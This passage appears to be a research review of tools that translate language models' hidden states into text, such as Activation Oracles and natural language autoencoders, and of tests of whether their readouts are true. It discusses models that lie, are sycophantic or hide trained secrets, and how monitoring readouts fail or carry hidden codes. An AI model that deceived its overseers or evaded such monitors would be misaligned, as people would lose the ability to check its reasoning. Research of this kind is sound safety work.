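The prior odds favor "60" over "72" by nine to one, so the translator writes "60" three times out of four even though the state favors 72. If it always writes its most likely text instead of sampling, it writes "60" every time. The readout is more likely to be "72" only when the state favors 72 by more than nine to one. Even at twenty to one, a translator that samples would write "60" 31% of the time.

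The prior still makes readouts more accurate on average, so a developer who wants a high average score has reason to keep it. If the target had correctly computed 60 and the state favored 60 by three to one, the prior would raise the probability of a correct readout from 75% to 96%. If the target gets nine out of ten such problems right, the translator's readouts will match what the target computed about 89% of the time with the prior and 75% of the time without it.

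A translator that ignored the state and always wrote the correct step would match 90% of the time, slightly more often than the other translator. But it would never match on the problems that the target gets wrong, whereas the other translator matches on 25% of them. Those problems are therefore the informative test cases, and a high average over problems that the target mostly gets right is weak evidence that a translator reads the state. Li and colleagues suggest a more general version of this test. They propose collecting inputs on which the target and the translator would give different answers, then checking whether the translator changes its answer when it receives the target's states.

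A test like this can mislead if the translator began as a copy of the target, because it may make the same mistake on its own. Researchers therefore also need to know what the translator answers from the prompt alone. The test can also mislead if the target's wrong answer didn't come from a specific wrong step. If the target was just guessing, its state contains no 72, so a readout that doesn't mention 72 hasn't failed.

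Reading more states may not help either. Suppose three states each independently favor 72 by three to one. Together they favor it by 27 to one, which is enough to overturn the prior, but only if the translator reads all three at once. If it reads them separately, it applies the prior each time, and a researcher who takes the majority answer would get "60" in 84% of cases.

### Why agreement with the prompt proves little

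Researchers often check a readout against the prompt, since they can't see what the model computed. A mismatch is a bad sign, but a match shows very little. For a model with fixed weights θ and no randomness, the state at a given layer and position is a function of the prompt x:

h = f_θ(x)

The state therefore can't contain more information about the problem than the prompt does, but it can contain as much. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, no two token sequences produce the same full set of final-layer states. Those states therefore determine the whole prompt, although recovering it from them may be hard.

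According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), a model's states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. By the same reasoning, if someone can recover "12" and "5" from the states and multiply them to get 60, the states contain 60, even when the model has computed 72. By that standard, a state encodes everything that follows from the prompt, so calling an answer "encoded" doesn't tell us whether the model computed it.

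In practice, it matters how easily the information can be extracted. If a very simple method can get 72 from a state, the target model has probably computed it, but if extraction takes a large language model, that model may have computed 72 itself. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to measure the difference by comparing predictions from a baseline alone with predictions from the baseline and the state together, so that the state gets credit only for what it adds. The paper's baseline was the identity of the word at that position. For a readout, a sensible baseline would be the prompt, given to a model as capable as the translator.

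A test that avoids the problem has to vary something other than the prompt. One option is to train the model on made-up facts, then ask the translator about them when the prompt doesn't mention them. Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues have both run such tests. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which tests whether oracles can recover a secret word from a model, includes two useful controls. One fixes the text of the model's response, so that the model's choice of words can't reveal the secret word. The other uses off-topic prompts such as "What is 15 times 27?" If an oracle still frequently names the secret word on these prompts, it is probably making it up.

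The other option is to keep the prompt the same, change the state by overwriting it or adding a direction to it, and check whether the readout changes to match.

Natural variation of this kind is harder to find in latent reasoning. When a model writes out a chain of thought, it usually picks its words with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to many different chains and states. In Coconut and CODI, each continuous thought is computed from the question and the thoughts before it, so the question determines the whole sequence. Huginn starts from random noise, so two runs on the same prompt can at least pass through different states.

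### Many texts for one state

Rebuilding the state from the readout avoids the comparison with the prompt, but it can give a true text and a false one the same reward. The reconstructor AR may produce the same reconstruction from two different texts, z₁ and z₂, or two reconstructions equally far from the original state h. In either case ‖h − AR(z₁)‖ = ‖h − AR(z₂)‖, so both texts get the same reward even if only one is true.

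Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a readout with two parts. One lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that the state responds to, and the other explains the state as a decision to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the state. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

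In their terms, the first part *identifies* the state and the second *characterizes* what it does. Another of their examples involves a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first hints at how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. (They concede that a real reconstructor would not treat the two phrases exactly alike.)

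*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes a similar argument by comparing two games. In the training game, one player describes a state and the other tries to rebuild it from the description. In the monitoring game, a player must pick out the true account from several rivals. The training game doesn't require a description to rule out any of these rivals.

Truth alone wouldn't be enough either, because many texts are true of the same state and some, such as "the model is processing text", are true of every state. Denamganaï measures how informative a text c is by −log μ(c), where μ(c) is the share of states it is true of, so a text that is true of every state scores zero. A good readout should be true and score as high as possible. The reconstruction reward doesn't directly measure truth or informativeness, and in a small test it ranked true accounts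 above versions with a single false claim only slightly more often than chance.

False text can help the reconstructor. Lek and colleagues show a readout for a text about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout gives his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but "Ellzell" ends in the same four letters as "Grizzell", which may well have helped to rebuild the state. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes similar cases, in which the rebuilt state depends on the wording of a false claim.

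A good reconstruction score is therefore not enough to show that a readout is true, though it doesn't follow that most readouts with good scores are false. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words in a readout can pick out something that matters to the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a readout and used the rebuilt states to steer the model, it often changed its rhyme to match. Šekrst and Geld answer that the steering, rather than the score, showed that the words mattered to the model, which seems right.

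### Content that goes unused, and content that resists wording

A model may not use everything in its states. On logic puzzles, for example, the Coconut and CODI models rarely needed their states at all. The layers above a state h compute an output g(h), which may not depend on everything h contains. If adding a vector u to h leaves the output unchanged, so that g(h + u) = g(h), a translator can still read whatever u represents. Describing it even lowers an autoencoder's loss, because squared error weights all directions equally, including those the model doesn't use.

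In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states) could read an intermediate value with an accuracy of 0.64 before the model began to write out its reasoning. The researchers then replaced the whole state at either of two positions, from the twelfth layer up. In 40 pairs of problems, this never changed the value that the model went on to write. The written reasoning restated the equation for that value, so the model presumably worked it out again. Even a perfectly accurate readout of the early value would not have explained the answer.

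A model's states can also contain information that its text leaves out. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to write explanations of code. The models' states matched the labels from an automatic checker 98.6% of the time, but their explanations fluently described unrelated algorithms. These models were explaining their own claims rather than translating another model's states, but a translator is also a language model and could fail in the same way.

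Some content may have no good wording, partly because a model's state can hold more information than a readout. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token readout can carry at most about 8,300 bits, and fluent English carries far less. One state in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, or about 65,500 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that is surely unimportant detail, but the details that training preserves in the readout may not be the ones an auditor needs.

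Other content might be impossible to put into words, however long the description, like the hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't name. A latent-reasoning model might hold a weighted blend of several half-finished answers, or track a quantity with no counterpart in how people solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and report that it doesn't seem to have limited their audits so far.

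When the translator can make nothing of a state, the reader may have no way of noticing. In that case, P(state | text) is the same for every text and cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving P(text | state) = P(text). The translator writes what it would have written without seeing the state, so the reader gets a fluent, plausible sentence where there should be a blank.

### The case for translators

A translator can invent more when it has more to work with. Li and colleagues could reconstruct prompts very accurately from all of a prompt's states, but much less accurately from a single state, so a translator that receives one state and no question has less material for a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast using such a translator with asking the target model whether it thought it was being tested. The target could reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed the first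 time, and a deceptive model could lie. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to draw such extra conclusions, and that it may report honestly even when the target would not, because its training rewards it for describing the state fully.

That is a good argument against one kind of error, but a single state may still contain both the 12 and the 5. When a state provides less evidence, the prior counts for more.

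The main alternatives to natural-language readouts also have limitations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state to detect one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks a state down into a combination of features from a fixed list, but the list can be incomplete, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Because both methods apply simple operations to the state, they are presumably less able to add information that isn't there. They may also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated, nonlinear form, and a list of active features can leave out how they relate. For example, a sentence can specify whether there are 60 pencils or 60 boxes, but the separate features "60", "pencils" and "boxes" don't.

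There is also direct evidence that the prior doesn't always determine the readout. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that a target model had learned in extra training, even though the facts weren't in the text the model was processing.

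## Tests of where a readout's content comes from

Karvonen and colleagues ran that test because an earlier one, by Li and colleagues, had the opposite result. Li's group taught a model facts about made-up people and found that existing translators mostly produced something other than those facts. Both groups read ordinary states from models that reason in words, where it is easier to control what each model knows.

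### Answering from the prompt alone

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark that earlier researchers had used to show that translators work. Each item has a subject, a relation and an object, such as United States, currency, dollar. The target model processes a short text that mentions the subject, such as a phrase about the back of a New Zealand fifty-cent coin. The translator receives the target's states and has to complete "The official currency of x". Its answer counts as correct if the object appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens.

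They then gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, with no states at all. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in both roles, this plain prompting averaged 0.64 over six categories of facts. The translator trained on LatentQA data also averaged 0.64. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though it had 32 attempts at each question: the researchers patched the state into every layer in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them. With another 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral, the averages were 0.68 for prompting, 0.61 for the trained translator and 0.27 for Patchscopes. (Patchscopes is also unstable. Running the same evaluation in a different order raised its Llama average to 0.49.)

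If a model with no access to the states scores as well as the translator, this benchmark can't be used as evidence of privileged information. A high score can show at most that the states still contain what was in the text. The tie doesn't prove, however, that the translator answered from the prompt.

The translator never received the prompt. Li and colleagues tested whether input inversion could explain the translator's score. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the target's states at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. With the states from every position, the reconstructions scored 95 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the originals, and Llama's answers again averaged 0.64.

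With a single state, the overlap was only 13 for the better of two inversion models. Answers from these garbled texts still averaged about 0.30, while Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 when limited to the same source layer and a single attempt. So input inversion followed by general knowledge is enough to explain the scores on this benchmark, although a translator could still have reached them another way.

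### Facts that only one model knows

Li and colleagues' test with made-up facts can show where a readout's content comes from. It uses PersonaQA, a set of 72 fictional people with six attributes each: a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Li and colleagues trained the target model on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. At test time, the target's prompt was only "My name is" followed by the name, and the translator had to supply an attribute.

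There are three versions. In the first, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and he comes from France and likes skiing. The third has invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. With Llama as the target, accuracy on the country was as follows:

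| Method | Attributes suit the name | Shuffled | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Translator trained on LatentQA data | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A translator can beat a prompt-only baseline by a wide margin without having read anything except the name. In the first column, the trained translator is right twice as often as the model that has only the prompt. With Ministral the gap is larger, 1.00 against 0.03, but Li and colleagues attribute much of it to the format of the answers. The prompted model tends to ramble or refuse and runs out of tokens, whereas the translator has learned to answer briefly. After shuffling, the Ministral translator's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.01.

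Shuffling rules out stereotypes as a source of correct answers, but it doesn't show what the translator wrote instead. To find out, the researchers scored readouts from the target with shuffled facts against the original attributes. The trained translator named the country that suited the person's name 94% of the time. If the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the readout would nearly always give his country as Pakistan. This is an extreme case of the pencil problem described earlier.

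Patchscopes is an apparent exception, scoring 0.24 on favorite sports and 0.27 on board games even after shuffling, but this may be partly because it again had 32 attempts. When Li and colleagues let a prompted model guess 32 times with no states, it scored 0.19 on both. The number of popular sports is limited, so 32 guesses will often include the right one.

The invented version removes lucky guesses of this kind, and both translators scored zero on every attribute. The target had learned the facts reasonably well, completing 86% of the countries and 50% of the board games when prompted in words. But the test is harsh, because to answer "Veloria" a translator has to spell out a word it has never encountered. Also, a fact stored in a model's weights need not appear in its states until the prompt calls for it, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does little to call for any of these facts.

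Li and colleagues checked whether the facts were in the states. They made a larger invented set, with 200 people but at most ten options per attribute, and trained linear probes on the target's states for 160 of them. On the other 40 people, the probes' accuracy averaged about 0.25. Always guessing the most common option would get at least 0.10, so the states seem to carry a weak trace of the facts. A translator that had first learned the invented facts about the 160 people did about as well as the probes. The researchers conclude that a translator may need to share the target's knowledge before it can report it. The extra training may instead have taught the translator which ten countries to guess from.

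The reverse test is easier to interpret because the target was an ordinary Llama and only the translator had been trained on facts about the invented people. A faithful translator would score zero, since the target contains no such facts. The trained translator named the "correct" attribute in 12% of cases for countries and up to 45% for foods, and Patchscopes did so in 24% to 50%. Some of these answers may be lucky picks from a short list, but only the translator had been trained on that list. All of these correct-looking answers are confabulations, because the target cannot be their source.

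Li and colleagues also tried leading questions. They gave the trained translator the states for the New Zealand coin and insisted in the question that the currency must be the shekel. The translator answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". When they only suggested the forint and added "I'm not sure", it answered with the New Zealand dollar instead. Misleading suggestions like these reduced accuracy considerably on average, while harmless rewording reduced it by about 0.04.

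A less prominent experiment gave a more positive result. The researchers gave the target model a prompt that described a person from the shuffled set without naming them and ended with "Their name is". They then patched the target's states into a model that had not learned the shuffled facts. With states from the last layers, this second model produced part of the right name up to 14% of the time, but never the full name. By those layers the target was about to write the first name, so the name was already close to being an output word. Li and colleagues say vocabulary projection would be a better tool for this.

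### Secrets that oracles did recover

The original PersonaQA was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people. They used only shuffled attributes, which stereotypes can't predict but which are still ordinary words. On the open models, patching states into an untrained model gave about 5% accuracy and an Activation Oracle gave about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles had never learned the shuffled facts and had trained only on states from the original model, before any fine-tuning.

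The training data is probably part of the reason the oracles succeeded even to this extent, when the LatentQA translator had scored 3% on countries. On Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data did poorly, much as Li and colleagues would predict, and that adding the other tasks improved it a lot. Writing out nearby text helped most, perhaps because it gives the oracle practice with a far wider range of states.

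Training can't be the whole explanation, because all the training mixes performed about equally well for Claude. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have learned the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracle mattered. The two versions of PersonaQA also differ in their people, target models and scoring, so 3% and 14% are only roughly comparable.

It is hard to say how good 14% is. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, which is close to guessing. Facts that fragile may barely register in the states. (Oddly, for Llama and Qwen the oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the targets themselves.)

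The secret-word test gives stronger evidence. Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 copies of the model Gemma 2 to play a guessing game in which each copy hints at one word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. Karvonen and colleagues gave each copy a prompt that demanded the word, took the states from the prompt, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

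Input inversion can't explain these successes because the word appears nowhere in the prompt, so even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt wouldn't reveal it. The translator's prior can't explain them either, because without the states the oracle would receive the same input for all 20 copies and could be right, on average, at most one time in 20.

In another test, the targets had learned to assume that the user was male or female and to deny knowing which. The oracle identified the assumed gender about 97% of the time. In a third, the target received an extra, encoded instruction, and the oracle recovered it in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This result is weaker evidence of privileged information, since anyone who can decode the prompt can read the instruction. On two of the three tests, the oracles also matched or beat the best method that used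 only the target's text, which had the target continue from a phrase like "The secret is".

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) repeated the secret-word test on a larger scale, with four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. It also compared free answers with a forced choice, in which the answer was whichever of the 20 possible words was most likely under the oracle.

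| Target model | Free answer | Forced choice of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

Guessing would give 5% in either column. In most of the wrong free answers, the oracle wrote something generic like "secret" or "password", often borrowed from the question, or wrote nothing, rather than naming another secret word. When forced to choose on these same samples, it picked the right word a third to a half of the time. An oracle can therefore fail to report something it has picked up from the state, because it gives more common words a higher probability. The results also depend heavily on where in the model the state comes from. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% with states from halfway up and 41% with states from three-quarters of the way up.

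These experiments show that a translator can report something that exists only in the target. But the secret words are unusually easy to report, because training repeatedly reinforced one word in each target and the prompt asked for it directly. An intermediate step of reasoning, by contrast, might appear in only one state.

### Oracles on ordinary reasoning

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tests the released oracles on tasks closer to what a safety researcher would want, mostly with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. About half of the oracle's free-form answers were too vague to check. For instance, while the target was working on a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, the oracle gave the gist of the problem but no specifics. Other answers were specific but wrong. On a question about arranging plates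 in a circle, the oracle mentioned the letters of the word "BANANA".

Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether correct answers came from more than nearby text. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary fact. For example, one version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. They searched the target's reasoning for neutral phrases that occurred in both versions, such as "That means we only need to", where the target's internal states should differ even though the words are the same.

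In this comparison, the words at the probed positions can't explain any difference between the oracle's verdicts on the two versions, but the verdicts differed in only one of 54 cases. The oracle never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. The target may not have detected the gap, in which case the oracle had nothing to find.

In another task, the oracle had to explain why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% were left (roughly 100 out of 2,300). They also edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake while keeping the probed words the same. In one case, they changed the method for checking 17 × 23 = 391 from an algebraic identity to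 a check of the last digit, and the oracle's explanation changed accordingly. However, the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the probed words. Across the 15 edited cases, every time the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from that position.

Qwen models contain information about topics that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. When asked whether the target was hiding something, the oracle distinguished sensitive topics from harmless ones every time. However, the oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen and contains the same information, and an ordinary Qwen given only the transcript did about as well. When the researchers withheld the target's states, the oracle revealed the censored facts more readily than it had with them, probably because its training had weakened the censorship.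 An auditor who saw only the normal run could easily have attributed the oracle's own information to the target's states. The reverse case of PersonaQA has much the same problem, but it was constructed, whereas this one arose on its own.

Some results were better. When the researchers pushed the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected it before a model reading the target's text could notice any change. The oracle also did better on multiple-choice questions, getting 66% right compared with 47% for a model that had only the probed words. There were only 15 questions, though, so the difference is about three correct answers.

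### Measuring better oracles

Bauer and colleagues set out to fix the oracle's vague and invented answers, and built a benchmark called AObench to measure their progress. Its eleven tasks include tests of missing facts, abandoned reasoning and secret words. One task again takes identical words from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. They adjust the overall score so that guessing gets zero.

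The original oracle recipe scored 0.244. Replacing the LatentQA examples with questions about the target's later reasoning raised this to 0.310, and the full set of changes raised it to 0.435. The oracle's score on the part of the benchmark that measures invention, where higher means less invention, rose from 69% to 85%. Much of that gain came from adding the target's states more strongly, which raised the score from 79% to 85%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative improvement but still low. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and those in ease of use substantial.

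The invention score combines tasks such as naming the right subject area and avoiding claims that are obviously wrong given the text. An oracle would do very well on some of these if it reconstructed the text perfectly and answered from that. So a better score means that the oracle's answers fit the text better, but it doesn't establish that they describe the target's reasoning. The task with identical words is a better test of whether they do, and Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on it.

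They also argue that some of the earlier failures came from how people tested the oracles. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes/no question. On one test for sycophancy, where the target changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in a sycophantic case than in an honest one 83% of the time. Jakkli and colleagues got only 60% on a similar ranking measure, with a larger model and different examples, so the bias towards "No" may not explain all of the earlier failures.

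The number of states also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle why a target was about to backtrack, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's state and 2.10 with the states from the last 50 tokens. The oracle matched an ordinary Qwen that had the full text when given about 20 states, and did better than it when given 50.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the oracle had special training and the ordinary Qwen had none. A stricter baseline would be a second model trained exactly as the oracle was, but on the text instead of the states. Bauer and colleagues mention in a footnote that they ran this baseline early in the project and that it performed about as well as the oracle, but they don't trust the result enough to offer it as strong evidence. If it held up across all tasks, they say, oracles could still be useful for finding out what a particular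 state contains, but for monitoring a model they would offer nothing beyond reading its text. This baseline is the most demanding form of Li and colleagues' prompt-only baseline, and it seems to be the most important experiment that nobody has yet reported properly.

Newer benchmarks measure different things, and it is easy to confuse them. The comparison in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* tests whether translators can answer questions about the text that a state came from. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03, SelfIE 0.12, Activation Oracles 0.42 and LatentQA 0.48. The paper's own translator scored 0.61 after several rounds of extra training that rewarded it for keeping the right names and numbers. (The extra training also made it repetitive: in 28% of its outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with under 1% before.)

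Here LatentQA outperforms Activation Oracles, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found that LatentQA training alone did worse on secrets and personal facts. These results don't conflict, because the first test measures how well a method recovers the input, while the second measures how well it finds information that isn't in the input. A translator for latent reasoning needs the second ability. Lek and colleagues point to another benchmark, CHIVE, which tests whether interpretability tools help people predict a model's behavior better than they could from its prompt alone.

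### Deciding which answers to trust

Oracles are right some of the time, but their own confidence ratings don't help identify which answers are correct. Torrielli and colleagues had each oracle rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma 2 wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly is a much better test of its answer than asking how confident it is. In one example where the secret word was "blue", the oracle rated itself 100% confident in both a right answer and a wrong one. Over 20 samples, it gave the right answer 75% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten samples per question. Their oracle got 47% of secret words right overall, but 94% when at least eight of the ten samples agreed. Only 19% of the questions reached that level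 of agreement.

The forced choice gives an even better signal. When Torrielli and colleagues kept only the most confident half of the oracle's answers, at least nine in ten were correct for every target. But a forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have. They would have to rely on repeated sampling or on the probability of the free answer, and then check the top candidates by hand.

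Agreement between samples is also likely to be more reliable for secret words than for other content. Without information from the state, the oracle isn't especially likely to guess "blue" over "moon", so when it keeps giving the same word, that word probably comes from the state. In PersonaQA, the name alone suggests a country. A translator that names the stereotyped country 94% of the time would presumably give the same answer on nearly every sample, so its mistakes would pass the filter. The same could happen when a math problem has an obvious next step.

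## What rebuilding the state from the text does and does not guarantee

Natural language autoencoders have a check that oracles lack, because their training rewards text that helps rebuild the state. A high FVE shows that the text depends on the state, but not that its sentences are true. Several groups have measured how often the sentences are true, all using ordinary states from models that reason in words.

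### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims that are easiest to check, which are those about the text the target model was processing. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on text like that used in pretraining. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the claims from each readout, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged whether the text supported them. (It sometimes put claims in the wrong category.)

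| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | A supposed quotation from the text | 24% |

A reader can tentatively trust a readout's theme, but should assume that any name or quotation in it is wrong unless something else supports it.

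Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, one readout mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't name that source. A model processing such a text could easily represent that source in its state. If it did, the claim would be true of the state, but this test would still count it as an error because it is false about the text.

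The test also leaves out the claims that matter most to an auditor, such as the claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results cover only claims about the input. Claims about the model's thinking could be more or less accurate than those, and there is no ground truth to check them against. The researchers did find some independent evidence for the readouts, because features from sparse autoencoders generally supported them, but the readouts were often more specific than the features.

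When the researchers ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once. They therefore read mainly for themes and give more weight to repeated claims. This is sensible, although a wrong guess can also recur if the verbalizer's prior makes it likely.

The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek and colleagues had a language model split the autoencoders' readouts into claims and compare each claim with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma 3 12B, and 76% for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation were counted as neither supported nor unsupported.

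Yet the same readouts were quite informative. A judge that had only the readout could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time, and it got 79% to 86% on questions about features such as topic, tense and sentiment. Knowing the theme is probably enough to answer many of these questions, so Lek and colleagues also wrote questions about pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A readout that mentions only that a book was lent doesn't help the judge decide who lent it.

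With no readout, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 50%. In the three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the correct readout typically raised this to between 60% and 67% after the warm start, and to between 68% and 82% late in training. So the readouts come to carry details specific to their text, even though most of their claims are false. Training had a larger effect on the readout from the *other* text, which became much more misleading.

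### Which words the reconstructor relies on

If the reconstructor relied only on true claims, an auditor could test a claim by deleting it, rebuilding the state, and seeing whether the error went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends are in the right direction, but too noisy to establish whether a particular claim is true.

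*Train the Model, Not the Reader* takes a stricter approach, changing a claim instead of deleting it. For a claim c in a readout z, the audit produces a second readout z′ in which only c is different, and measures the drop

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z′)

Reconstruction quality is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readouts from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder scored 0.84. They contained 1,517 specific claims, and changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because the method is not very sensitive. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Still, a verbalizer could clearly get most individual names and numbers wrong and lose almost no reward.

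The paper concludes that the score depends mainly on the overall gist. A developer's informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B seems to contradict this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in 400 readouts with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.22. Rewriting the descriptions of topic and style, while keeping the specifics, lowered it by only 0.07. About 90% of the specific claims in these readouts were false.

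The two results are compatible if the information is spread across many words, so that replacing any one word matters little but replacing all of them matters a lot. The position of the words matters too. Readouts from the open models usually end with a paragraph that quotes and discusses the last token of the text. In a test on Gemma 3 12B, removing this paragraph greatly increased the error, while removing the other two made little difference.

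Much of the remaining text may be padding. In one set of training runs on Qwen3-8B, a small length penalty made the readouts 28% shorter with no loss of FVE. A stronger penalty made them about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by 0.015. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, so it is unclear how many claims disappeared.

### Tests for hidden codes

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, they could develop a private code in which a phrase reliably stands for something other than its ordinary meaning. The text would then mislead a human reader even if the reconstruction were perfect.

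Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting readouts without changing their meaning. They shuffled the points, paraphrased the sentences and translated them into French. These changes should break a code that depends on word order or particular English words. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so they found little evidence of hidden codes.

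Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One compressed the readout to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers point out that both remove information, so a drop is expected. The second result is still informative because the reconstructor did worse without claims that could not all be true. In the readout that gave Di'Jonn Grizzell three different wrong names, for example, each name may have supplied part of the clue.

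Translating the text into French also leaves names and numbers unchanged. If "Ellzell" helps to rebuild a state that encodes "Grizzell", it will help just as much in a French sentence. So these tests are good evidence against codes in the phrasing, but they can't rule out that false content helps to rebuild the state.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* shows that such signals can arise in ordinary training. The experiments used small models and two kinds of text, a story and a marketplace. Both were generated from templates so that every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. The share of claims it depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. One of these signals used a claim about a fact that the target model had not yet reached in the text.

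The paper then reports results with a separately trained reconstructor in place of the original. The reconstruction had depended on 53% to 89% of the claims that carried codes, and with the new reconstructor it depended on 8% to 23% of them, while true claims kept their influence. Auditors can use this swap as a test, because a claim that helps only the original reconstructor probably doesn't mean what it appears to mean. It's uncertain how often claims carry codes in large models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen text degenerate into a code in their warm-started runs, though they think enough training would probably produce one eventually.

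### Starting from false descriptions

The verbalizer is first trained on Claude's guesses about what a model is "thinking about". If reconstruction training forced the text to be true, bad initial guesses shouldn't matter much. A replication on Qwen2.5-7B in the summer of 2026 tested this by changing the guesses. It used Anthropic's released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and its normal run reached an FVE of 0.70.

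In the first experiment, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer added this sentence to all its readouts. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run, the sentence had disappeared. Readouts were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every state takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

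For the second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". This was harder to remove, but not by much. Carthage appeared in 9% of readouts after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. By the end it appeared in two out of 1,000, neither of them admiring. (One was about Carthage College.)

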